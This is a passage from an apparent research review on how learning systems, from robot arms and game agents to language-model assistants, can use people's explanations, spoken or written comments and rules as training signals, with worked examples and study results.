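People who compared every feature found the task harder, more frustrating and slower than people who only compared mushrooms. The group that compared mushrooms and also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on any of these measures, which is odd because they had more to do. With 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that writing descriptions takes no extra effort.

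### When the robot names the feature before a demonstration

In two user studies from 2026, the explanation runs from the robot to the person, who responds without giving any reason.

People can't attend to everything when they demonstrate a task, so *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May, proposes a system that looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. A teacher who cares about the distance to a laptop and pays attention to it will keep that distance fairly constant. If it varies widely, the teacher either didn't care or was concentrating on something else, and the system asks for new demonstrations to find out which.

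The 12 participants guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug across a table. They all knew the four aims: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, and keep away from the laptop and from people. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for a demonstration without further guidance, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about, which was always the right one.

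The score measures how good the robot's chosen trajectories are under the true reward, where 1 is the full range among the test trajectories. New demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 after an explanation, but lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. The difference between conditions was significant (F(2, 22) = 14.94, p < 0.001) but small on this scale.

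Most of this benefit came from how the system used the demonstrations. After an explanation, it treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about the named feature and relied on the old ones for the rest. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from knowing what each demonstration was about, which a person's stated reason could in principle also provide.

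People's workload averaged 25.6 out of 100 with the explanation, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after the robot's attempt, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.48). Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. The explanation's wording was ambiguous. Some people took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" to mean that they should keep the arm at a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could, which accounts for much of the wide spread in their demonstrations.

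### When the robot names the feature before a comparison

The same team's October study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with choices between two simulated trajectories. It tested two ways of using the knowledge that a feature is uncertain.

One method is to change the system's starting belief, or prior. The system keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the uncertain one, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. Its queries then concentrate on the uncertain feature. The other method is to tell the person which feature to focus on. The system then interprets each answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

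Twelve people each used both the ordinary and the changed prior, with and without an explanation. They answered ten queries in each of two tasks. After ten queries, the changed prior had improved the learned reward (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < 0.001, partial η² = 0.920). Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after the other effects are removed. The table gives the effect of the explanation.

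| Outcome | Effect of naming the feature | F(1, 11) | Partial η² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Better | 71.92 | 0.867 | < 0.001 |
| Ease of answering | Easier | 15.31 | 0.582 | 0.002 |
| Understanding the queries' purpose | Better | 6.66 | 0.377 | 0.026 |
| Workload | Lower | 16.37 | 0.598 | 0.002 |
| Feeling that the queries covered what mattered | No significant effect | 2.96 | 0.212 | 0.113 |

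The two measures reinforced each other (F = 15.33, p = 0.002, partial η² = 0.582). When used alone, they helped about equally. Participants' rankings of the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231).

These effects are very large for a study of 12 people, partly because the set-up limited how much participants could differ. A program supplied the initial demonstrations, so everyone started from the same flawed reward. The experimenters also told participants the aims, showed them three good trajectories and gave the system the correct list of uncertain and irrelevant features.

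In simulations where only one feature was uncertain, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. Ten queries may be too few for this decline to appear. Each answer gave information only about the named feature, so its weight kept growing at the expense of the others. One participant noticed the same difficulty and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors".

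### What this says about people's own reasons

Both 2026 studies show that directing people's attention to the right feature can make their answers more useful. Neither study asked people to find the feature themselves or trained on reasons they gave, so neither tested human explanations as a training signal.

The condition in which the robot first showed its own attempt comes closest to explaining a fault, because participants had to watch flawed behaviour and work out what the robot had misunderstood. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports that they frequently picked the wrong feature, although they knew there were only four aims. Most people in the kitchen crowd study did identify the cause, but those failures were simpler. A robot arm can pass a little too close to both a laptop and a person in one movement, and an observer may reasonably object to the one the system isn't asking about.

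### Features missing from the list

In all of these methods, people can only pick features that the system already represents. A feature can be represented even if it never varied in training. In Lava Land, the training data contained no lava, but the tester could still point it out because "lava" was on the list. If it had not been on the list, no choice between explanations could have introduced it. Mahmud and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the intended reward can be expressed with the given features.

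A passenger who dislikes frequent lane changes could not give that reason to Basu and colleagues' car, because its seven features include closeness to the centre of the lane but not how often the car changes lanes. The passenger could skip the question or pick the nearest option. If they picked the nearest option, the car might learn to stay in the middle of each lane but still change lanes constantly. The system would treat the answer like any other, because it has no way to record that the real reason was missing.

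Swapping unmentioned features can add contradictions to the training data. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a language model matched people's descriptions to eight features of a flight, such as its price, airline and number of stops, but not its legroom. If someone chose flight A only for its legroom, the system would treat all eight features as irrelevant and could swap them all. That would exchange A and B but leave the answer unchanged, so the training data would contain both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

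The 2026 studies also assume a suitable list of features, though the full system can shorten it by prompting a language model to judge whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. The October version then pulls the weights of features judged irrelevant towards zero. This saves people from pointless questions about a fork on the table, but it could remove a feature that matters only to one unusual user.

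Even a feature with the right name may not measure what the person means. In a kitchen demonstration, Merker and colleagues measured distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so the robot's gripper could pass close to the stove's edge while the system recorded a comfortable distance. The robot could therefore come too close even if someone had picked "distance to the stove" from the list.

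## Experiments with free-form spoken and written comments

People who speak or write freely can give reasons that no one had listed in advance, but the learner still has to connect their words to something it can measure or do. In the kitchen crowd study, researchers made these connections by hand. In the experiments below, software makes most of them, and the comments change an agent's reward or its choice of actions.

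### Sorting speech into advice and warnings

In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded five people explaining aloud how to play a Mario Bros. game they had just played, in which the player collects coins and avoids enemies and chasms. The researchers asked them to imagine a listener who knew nothing about the game, so the participants explained the task rather than anything an agent had done wrong.

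The researchers separated advice from warnings using sentiment analysis, which rates text as positive, neutral or negative. They treated positive and neutral sentences ("Jump on enemies") as advice and negative ones ("Do not fall into chasms") as warnings.

The software was trained on film reviews, and it often rated advice as negative because ordinary talk about the game mentions enemies, shooting and holes. One example was "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it." Only 47% of the sentences it rated as negative in the free-form explanations were warnings. The researchers therefore split each negative sentence into clauses and treated it as advice if at least half of the clauses were positive or neutral. This raised overall accuracy from 56% to 83%.

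The repair would misread some warnings as advice. "If you see a shell, do not walk into it" has one neutral clause and one negative clause, so by the same rule it would count as advice to walk into the shell. Complaints about behaviour often have this form, with a neutral description of the situation followed by what the agent should not have done. The study had few warnings to test this on. When the researchers asked for one recommended action per object, only four of the 44 sentences were warnings.

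The next step ties each piece of advice to an object and an action. The agent keeps a table of action values for each kind of object and scores an action by adding its values for all the objects in view. A recommendation temporarily sets an action's value for an object to 2,000, and a warning sets it to −2,000. Suppose a person recommends walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against walking left for coins and walking right for enemies. With a coin and an enemy in view, jumping right scores 2,000, walking right 0 and walking left −2,000, so the agent jumps right.

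The agent learns from experience how far away the enemy should be, so the person giving advice doesn't have to specify it. The agent tries the advice a set number of times in each position (25 in the paper's example), then drops the temporary value and relies on the rewards it has collected. One agent learned that jumping right works when an enemy is at a middle distance and fails when the enemy is directly overhead. The agent can also recover from bad advice, although mediocre advice was sometimes harder to unlearn than advice designed to do harm, because following it still earned some reward.

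Software could sort the spoken sentences fairly well, but Krening and colleagues did not train the agents on them, so the recordings do not show that an agent could learn from speech. They instead trained the agents on a survey in which the same people matched pictures of objects to actions on a list. With the best participant's answers, Mario fell into chasms about 16% of the time after 400 trials, compared with 34% without advice. For another participant, adding warnings to the advice roughly doubled the reward.

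People also left a lot out of their explanations. Chasms were the leading cause of death in the game, yet nobody gave usable advice about them in the free explanations. Three people did when asked about objects one by one, and all five did in the survey. Asking for spoken advice in a fixed form produced more usable sentences (27 instead of 19), but nearly all were just advice to jump. The researchers attribute this to the effort of remembering the objects and phrasing the answer at the same time.

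### A corpus of comments from human teachers

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) collected comments that teachers made on behaviour they had just watched. They paired 208 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk into 104 teams, each with a teacher and a learner. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a board and collect coloured shapes. The board had 20 shapes, five in each corner, and the learner had time to reach only one corner.

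Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Its colour showed whether the value was positive or negative, and its shape showed how large it was. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, the teacher could write anything to the learner, with no time limit, before the pair moved on to a new board. Each pair played ten rounds, and together the pairs produced 1,040 messages. The researchers kept all of them, including the irrelevant and exasperated ones.

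The comments are real, but the preferences behind them are not the teachers' own, because the experimenters assigned each person a reward function, as in Peng and colleagues' mushroom study.

Sumers and colleagues divide the comments into three kinds. An evaluative comment judges what the learner did ("Not a good move"). An imperative comment says what it should have done ("Top left would have been better"). A descriptive comment is about the features ("I think Yellow is bad"), and it is a feature explanation if it refers to a fault. Evaluative comments appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to describe features at first and switch to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth board, descriptions became more common again.

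### From a sentence to a reward estimate

The reward has nine weights, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. To update them, the learner needs a comment's sentiment, as a number ζ, and a list f of how much the comment concerns each feature.

The simplest version, the "literal" model, splits a message at its punctuation and treats each piece separately. Standard software scores the sentiment from −1 to 1, and the model multiplies this by 30. A classifier that the researchers trained on 685 hand-labelled comments then decides which kind each piece is, with an F1 score of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect). The kind determines f:

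- for an evaluative comment, f counts the objects the learner collected;
- for an imperative comment, f counts the objects in the corner it mentions;
- for a descriptive comment, f marks the features it names.

The model then scales f so that its entries add up to 1. It assumes that the sentiment equals the average weight of the features concerned, plus some noise:

ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₉w₉ + noise

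where wⱼ is the reward for feature j and the noise has a variance of ½. Each weight starts with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 25, so the model initially expects it to lie roughly between −10 and 10. After the first comment, Bayes' rule gives each weight the estimate

wⱼ = 25fⱼζ / (25(f₁² + … + f₉²) + ½).

### One comment of each kind

The comments and sentiment scores below come from the study, but the collections of objects are made up. In each case the learner starts with no knowledge. Suppose the teacher's favourite objects are pink squares, and yellow objects lose points.

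In the descriptive example, the teacher writes, "The light-blue squares are high valued", with a sentiment of 13. The teacher names one feature, so that feature's entry in f is 1. The estimated weight for light-blue squares becomes 25 × 13 / 25.5 = 12.7, and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 0.7. The other eight weights stay at 0.

In the evaluative example, the learner collects three pink squares and a yellow circle, and the teacher writes, "Keep it up excellent" (sentiment 17). Now f is ¾ for pink squares and ¼ for yellow circles. The denominator is 25 × (0.5625 + 0.0625) + 0.5 = 16.125, so pink squares rise to 19.8 and yellow circles to 6.6. The learner has given the yellow circle part of the credit, although collecting it lost points.

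**Imperative.** The teacher writes, "Top left would have been better" (sentiment 17). That corner holds two pink squares, two pink triangles and a yellow triangle, so f is 0.4 for pink squares, 0.4 for pink triangles and 0.2 for yellow triangles. Pink squares and pink triangles both rise to 17.9, and yellow triangles rise to 8.9. The model counts every object in the corner, even though the teacher might have wanted the learner to leave the yellow triangle alone.

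Some of these estimates are well above 10, the most any object can be worth, because the researchers chose the sentiment scale that made the learner perform well. The high estimates do little harm on their own, since the learner only has to find the best set of objects. It draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and collects the objects that would score highest under those weights.

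An explanation can change how the learner interprets a bare judgement it received earlier. Suppose that after praising three pink squares and a yellow circle, the teacher adds, "I think Yellow is bad", with a sentiment of −16. The entry for each of the three yellow shapes is ⅓. The estimate for yellow circles drops from 6.6 to −9.4, and the estimates for the other yellow shapes fall to −17.7. The estimate for pink squares rises from 19.8 to 24.9, although the teacher didn't mention them. If the yellow circle was bad, the pink squares must deserve more of the earlier praise.

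### Implied meaning and a learned alternative

The "pragmatic" model adds two assumptions about how people talk. First, it treats a comment with no clear sentiment, such as "top left" or "pink circles", as praise and sets ζ to 15. Second, it assumes that people mention what is worth knowing, so after every comment it also makes a negative update to all the features the comment did not concern. Features that nobody mentions therefore gradually become undesirable, whereas Peng and colleagues treated them as irrelevant. This suits a game about choosing which objects to collect, but it could lead a robot to avoid the sink if people comment only on the stove.

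A third learner, a small neural network, predicts the weights directly from a comment and a count of the objects collected. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds and created more examples by swapping colours and shapes in both the messages and the boards to cover all 36 possible reward functions.

The network averages its representations of the words, so word order has no effect, and "Pink is good, blue is bad" is represented the same way as "blue is good, pink is bad". It also had trouble with negative descriptions, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to how rarely these occurred in the data. The second weakness is serious for correcting unwanted behaviour, since a dissatisfied user would make comments like "I don't like the yellow ones".

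### Results with live teachers

The researchers then recruited 148 more people from Prolific to teach one of the three models live. The table gives the average score over ten boards as a percentage of the highest possible score. The recorded comments came from the earlier human pairs.

| Learner | Recorded comments | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal model | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
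| Pragmatic model | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic model did almost as well as the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. It beat the literal model by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) in an analysis that combined live and recorded teaching. Live and recorded teaching did not differ significantly overall, but live teaching gained an advantage as the rounds went on, presumably because teachers could respond to what the learner had just done.

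The researchers also gave each model a random series of comments of one kind, from many teachers, and tested it on 100 new boards after each comment. The pragmatic model averaged 58.2 with descriptive comments, 50.4 with evaluative ones and 31.7 with imperative ones. It therefore learned more per comment from descriptions of features than from praise or criticism, which bears directly on whether explanations reduce the number of judgements needed.

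This is some of the better evidence for that claim, since people wrote all the comments without being told what form to use. Still, the pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptive comments, and the task suited them unusually well. The reward depended only on nine kinds of object, and a short list of synonyms ("pink", "magenta", "violet") covered most of the words teachers used for them. The test boards contained the same nine kinds, so the study doesn't show whether a correction would carry over to anything new.

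### Templates for an action, a goal and a reason

A template avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting language while keeping the form of a sentence. In *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), the agent, which again plays a clone of Super Mario Bros., explains its plan in a sentence with gaps, and the user repairs the plan by changing what fills them. For example, the agent might explain that it plans to jump right to kill an enemy because an enemy is far ahead and slightly behind in height. The user picks the reason (features and their values), the action and the goal from menus, so the explanations are real but not free text.

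The three parts have separate uses in training:

1. The reason limits where the agent practises and where the correction will apply. The system builds a small training area that matches the chosen features.
2. The action guides exploration. The agent starts each attempt with the suggested action. After that, it mostly follows its old policy, with a 20% chance of a random action that rises by five percentage points each time it fails.
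3. The goal replaces the reward. Reaching it is the only thing that earns anything.

Practice ends once the agent has reached the goal three times. The system then computes a new policy, which replaces the old one in every state that matches the reason. The whole process takes five to 30 seconds.

Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning, eight of them with a background in computer science, tried to fix three faults that stopped the agent from finishing a level. Twelve fixed all three, taking about 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried to remove the faults by changing the reward and retraining from scratch. Of eight new agents, each taking three to seven hours to train, two still had all three faults and six had one. This supports the method as a quick repair tool, but the study had no condition in which users gave only an action or a goal, so it's unclear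 what the reasons added.

Only eight of the 13 participants could make every change they wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi attribute this to the agent's limited description of the game and the short time span of its plans.

A correction can also apply too widely if the user's reason names too few features. For example, the game's state includes whether a cliff is near. If a user names only the enemy's position, the patch applies with or without a cliff, and Mario may jump into a chasm if the short practice never included a cliff. Users can contradict themselves too, since a later patch may overwrite an earlier one in similar states.

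### Reward code from a written specification

Language models can now turn an ordinary sentence into a reward function written as a program. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) study what this program needs access to. The instructions, which the researchers appear to have written themselves, describe in advance how an agent should do its task rather than comment on something that went wrong.

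In one test, a simulated robot moves apples and eggs from a table to a sink. It should always deliver a different kind of item from the one before, and keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. The state and action in an ordinary reward r(s, a) don't show what the robot delivered last, much as the driving agent's state in the ITERS experiments left out recent lane changes. The researchers therefore divide the work into subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and use two rewards:

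- r_H(o⁻, s, o) for starting subtask o in state s after subtask o⁻;
- r_L(s, o, a) for taking action a during subtask o.

The first can reward alternating between apples and eggs, and the second can penalise going near the stool only on egg errands. GPT-4o writes eight versions of each. The system discards any that won't run or refer to nonexistent variables, trains agents on the rest, and keeps the agents that still complete the task.

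On a hand-written measure of stool avoidance, where 0 is perfect, agents with these two-level rewards averaged −3.75. Agents with ordinary rewards, written by the same model, averaged −35.20, which was worse than the −23.38 averaged by agents that received no instruction about the stool. In a third task, making a salad, an ordinary reward could in principle express the instruction about chopping order, but only 10% of the agents trained with one followed it perfectly, compared with 93% of those trained with two-level rewards.

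Thirty people who had supplied none of the language also watched videos from two of the three tasks and rated how well the agents followed the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the chopping order, the two-level rewards scored 4.47 and the ordinary rewards scored 1.70.

The comparison favours the two-level method in one respect. Its prompts separated instructions on choosing subtasks from instructions on carrying them out, whereas the ordinary version received one combined description. Someone complaining about a robot is unlikely to separate their complaint in this way.

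### Preference labels from a description

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method in which a language model uses a description to judge which of two outcomes is better, rather than writing the whole reward. EARS is for problems where running an agent to produce examples would be expensive or unsafe.

Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, first discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the restrictions. EARS then makes up outcomes by picking random totals for the features, and pairs outcomes that differ in at most two features. A language model that has read the description chooses the better outcome in each pair three times, and the majority choice is used. These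 choices determine each feature's weight in the reward.

No people took part in the experiments. Another language model wrote two kinds of description from the true reward. It wrote the "privileged" kind from the reward's program code and gave exact trade-offs. It wrote the "realistic" kind by filling in a form from a summary of the reward, using terms the researchers thought a careful person could manage.

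The table compares EARS with asking the language model for reward code. Each score measures how closely the learned reward's ranking of real trajectories matches the true reward's ranking, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The table covers four of the six objectives. Scores were low with either description for the other two, a pandemic objective and one that balances traffic speed against safe distances.

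| Objective | Code, realistic | Code, privileged | EARS, realistic | EARS, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: few critical cases, light and stable restrictions | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: low cost, no dangerous lows | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Exact descriptions had no consistent advantage, and the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between the three runs. How the language model used the description mattered more, at least for the first insulin objective, where comparing outcomes worked far better than writing code. But for traffic speed and safe distances, EARS did worse than direct code when both used the realistic description.

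The experiment does not show that ordinary people's descriptions are as good as exact ones. The language model wrote the realistic descriptions from a summary of the true reward, so they are vague about amounts but tend to mention every concern. The realistic version of the harder pandemic objective even includes the political cost of tightening restrictions when infections are low. The experiment tests the effect of imprecision, but people also omit concerns, as Krening and colleagues' participants did when they forgot the chasms. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open what kinds of description people can provide, and whether people could judge made-up outcomes that may be physically impossible.

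### Vague words and unnamed referents

All of these methods depend on grounding, which links words to objects, actions or times, but the words may be too vague to determine the reward. The realistic pandemic description allows strict measures only if critical cases are becoming "significant". In the true reward, having 1% of the population critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown, but "significant" could as easily mean 0.1%. In the Mario study, people who said "jump" presumably meant jumping onto or over something, but an agent that took the word literally would jump straight up and eventually lose the level.

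People also don't make clear what they are referring to. Some of Krening and colleagues' participants gave advice about "enemies" without saying whether that included shells, and others referred to "things coming at you". Some described what an object looked like instead of naming it. "Good job" doesn't mention any object, so Sumers and colleagues' literal model spreads the praise over everything the learner collected.

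### Comments tied to the wrong stretch of time

Applying a comment to the whole run is reasonable when the run is eight seconds of a game, but applying "not a good move" to an hour of housework would penalise hundreds of harmless actions for one mistake. Most users of the Mario templates said it was very important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began, so they had to do this part of the grounding themselves.

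The opposite error is to tie a comment about a whole stretch of behaviour to a single step. The instruction to avoid the stool covered the entire journey to fetch or deliver an egg. GPT-4o's ordinary rewards applied the penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an item, so the robot could pass close to the stool on the way without penalty. The state did not show which errand the robot was on, and picking up or putting down an item was the easiest part to detect.

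Automatic checks catch some grounding errors more easily than others. In the same study, the model sometimes invented a variable for the last item delivered, and the system could reject that code before training. But the stool penalty passed every check, because it ran without errors and the robot still delivered the food. A person watching the robot could notice the problem, but if they just repeated the instruction, the model might well attach it to the same moment again.

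## Comments from users of language-model assistants and agents

A language model is an agent whose state is the text of the conversation so far and whose actions each add one token, which is a word or part of one. A 300-word answer is therefore a trajectory of several hundred actions, and the complaint "that's not what I asked for" doesn't identify which of them were wrong. Unlike most of the agents in the earlier experiments, the model can read the complaint, and researchers use this ability to turn comments into training data.

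Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list. The assistant adds three paragraphs of explanation to the function, and the user replies, "Just the code, please." Developers can use this reply in several ways, each of which affects a different set of future answers. They can have a model rewrite the answer without the explanation and train on the new version. They can have an annotator mark the explanation as irrelevant, which gives a reward model an example of that fault. They can train the model to make its first answer more like the one it would have given if it had seen the reply in advance. They can also turn the reply into a rule for later conversations.

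### Training on a rewritten answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tried rewriting on summaries of posts from the website Reddit.

1. A version of GPT-3 that follows instructions summarises a post.
2. A person comments, in any wording, on the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes five new summaries.
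4. The model answers yes or no to whether each new summary is an improvement that takes in the comment. The summary with the highest average probability of "yes", over five wordings of the question, goes into the training data.
5. GPT-3 trains to produce that summary from the post alone.

The comment is absent from the last step, so the model has to learn to avoid the fault before anyone complains.

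The training set had 5,000 posts. Judges preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by people 31.3% of the time. The rate was 28.9% for training on the human-written summaries and 27.3% for training on the uncorrected summaries. These differences are small, given standard errors of 1.7 points. Using a reward model trained on plain comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries worked better than any of these. Combining the two methods reached 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

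The comments account for a fairly small part of the improvement in the rewrites. When the model was told only to improve its summary, judges preferred the new version to the old one 59.4% of the time. Adding the comment raised this to 63.9%, and adding the selection step raised it to 69.1%. So about two-thirds of the gain over 50% before selection came without any comment. The comments did steer the rewrites, which fixed the person's main point 49.6% of the time with the comment and 30.8% without it. But even the selected rewrites missed that point 43% of the time, and the ones that missed it still went into the training data.

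The judges may have partly rewarded longer summaries, regardless of what the comments asked for. Choosing the longest of the five rewrites beat a random choice 65% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing by the yes-or-no questions.

*HelpSteer3* (2025) collected critiques and edits of model answers from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions. Separate groups wrote the critiques and made the edits. The data trains one model to write critiques and another to edit answers in response to the critiques. These models then critique and edit new answers before the user receives them, which improves the answers without changing the model that wrote the first draft.

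### Marking the faulty words

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unsupported claims; and missing information. A small model wrote the answers from reference passages, which the annotators could also read.

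Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where a fault began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence or part of a sentence contained it. The researchers therefore trained one reward model to judge relevance in each stretch between commas or semicolons, another to judge facts in each sentence, and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer. The reward for the token at step t is

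rₜ = Σₖ wₖRₖ − β log(P(aₜ | sₜ) / P₀(aₜ | sₜ))

The sum covers every kind of fault k whose stretch of text ends at that token. Rₖ is the reward model's score, and wₖ is the weight given to that score. The last term penalises the model, P, for moving too far from its original version, P₀.

Wu and colleagues give the example of an answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitude. The first sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, is relevant (+0.3) but false (−0.5), for a total of −0.2. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and true, which scores 0.8, and the completeness of the answer adds 0.3 at the end. A reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which penalises the true sentence along with the false one.

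A side experiment on toxic language shows how much the placement of rewards alone can matter. The same program scored toxicity in two versions of the training. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the full text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before it minus the toxicity after it. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so both versions give the same total, apart from a constant and any discounting, and differ only in when they give it. The highest toxicity among four outputs averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the reward after each sentence.

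For the questions, the reward models were trained on about 2,800 annotated examples. Marking one answer took around six minutes, as long as comparing four answers. Judges then compared how models trained with marks and models trained with preferences answered 200 new questions. Answers from training with marks were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Judges rated them better overall in 30.5% of cases (61 answers) and worse in 24.5% (49), a gap that could easily be chance. Training with marks also produced fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text.

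Separate reward models can conflict. When Wu and colleagues removed the one for relevance, answers became about three-quarters longer and copied long passages from the references. When they removed the one for facts, answers became more direct but less accurate. A user who complains only about padding may therefore get shorter answers with more mistakes, unless another reward penalises factual errors.

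### Comparing the answer with hindsight

Marking spans requires annotators. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) instead use the model itself to identify which parts of its answer a comment affects.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The model first assigns a probability to each token yᵢ of its answer in the normal way. It then does so again with o added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The training signal for the token is

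Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)]

where π is the model's probability. Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely and tokens with a negative Aᵢ less likely. On average this is equivalent to training the model to match its own predictions with the comment in view.

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose (these numbers are invented) the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.80 without the complaint in its context and 0.84 with it. The signal is log(0.84/0.80) = 0.05, so training barely changes that word's probability. If the probability of the comma after it falls from 0.70 to 0.02, the signal is −3.56, which strongly discourages the model from continuing past "YES". Training may discourage the words after the comma less,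 because once the model has begun a longer sentence, the complaint doesn't make the rest of it much less likely.

The method needs no rewrite, no reward model and no decision about whether a message is a complaint. If the next message is irrelevant, the probabilities should hardly change, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show examples of this. However, the method depends on how well the model understands the comment, and the model is instructed to follow the comment even when the user is mistaken.

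They trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers followed by a reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, scores rose by 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, they rose by 0.2 to 1.3 points. The clearest loss was on hard prompts about mathematics and coding, where the smallest model's score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The main results compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show how much of the gain depended on users giving reasons.

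### Turning a comment into a rule

Rewrites, marks and hindsight all start from one answer, but a person who says "just the code, please" may want the same thing next time. If so, the developer has to decide whether the comment applies to every question about Python, every request for code or every question of any kind.

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) use the term "overgeneralisation" for a model applying such a rule where it doesn't belong. One of their rules is that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. In their method, C3PO, GPT-4 first lists categories of prompts where the rule might matter, such as data structures in various languages. For each category, it then writes prompts that the rule covers and similar prompts that it doesn't. Unrelated prompts come from a fixed collection.

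| Prompt | Does the rule apply? | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a basic Queue class in Python." | Yes | Prefer the code alone to the code with an explanation |
| "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | No, although it mentions Python | Its original answer |
| "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" | No, although it is about programming | Its original answer |
| "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | No | Its original answer |

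A model that learned "only code whenever Python comes up" might answer the question about Julia with a line of code that prints "Python". One that learned "never explain" might answer the question about Haiti with only a date. Training on the original answers to those two questions is meant to steer the model away from both interpretations.

For prompts that the rule covers, the model revises its own answer to follow the rule. It then trains on the pair with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the revised answer more likely relative to the original. The full loss is

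L = L_DPO(rule applies) + λ₁L_copy(unrelated) + λ₂L_copy(similar)

where each L_copy trains the model to reproduce its old answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much this counts.

Stephan and colleagues measure the result by comparing new answers with old ones. If only the new answer follows the rule, the score is 1. If both or neither do, it is 0, and if only the old one does, it is −1. For rules that a program can't check, GPT-4 gives a score in the same range. S_in is the average score over prompts where the rule applies. On other prompts any change is unwanted, so S_out is the average absolute score. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

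Suppose the model used to explain every answer, but now gives code without an explanation for eight out of ten Python tasks and also drops the explanation from three out of ten other answers. S_in is 0.8, S_out is 0.3 and the overall score is 0.75.

The experiments used 100 rules, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, and a small model called Mistral 7B.

| Method | Follows the rule where it applies (S_in) | Changes elsewhere (S_out) | Overall |
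|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| Rule in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus old answers where the rule doesn't apply | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on revised answers alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

Putting the rule in the prompt still made the model follow it most often. The overall score gives equal weight to failing to apply the rule and applying it where it isn't wanted, but a user may not. By these figures, the prompt would be better than C3PO only for a user who cares about three times as much about the rule being followed as about everything else staying the same. A newer model might also be much better than Mistral 7B at judging when a prompted rule applies.

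The rules in this study were easier to work with than most complaints because the researchers designed each one for a limited context, and the Python rule specifies when it applies. With a complaint like "Just the code, please", GPT-4 would have to guess when it applies while writing the prompts. Even the Python rule is hard to apply to a question like "Why does this Python function return None?", which is a specific Python coding question but needs an explanation as well as code. C3PO has no step for asking the user about such cases, and if GPT-4 misjudges whether the rule applies, the model is trained on that mistake.

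### How often users give a reason

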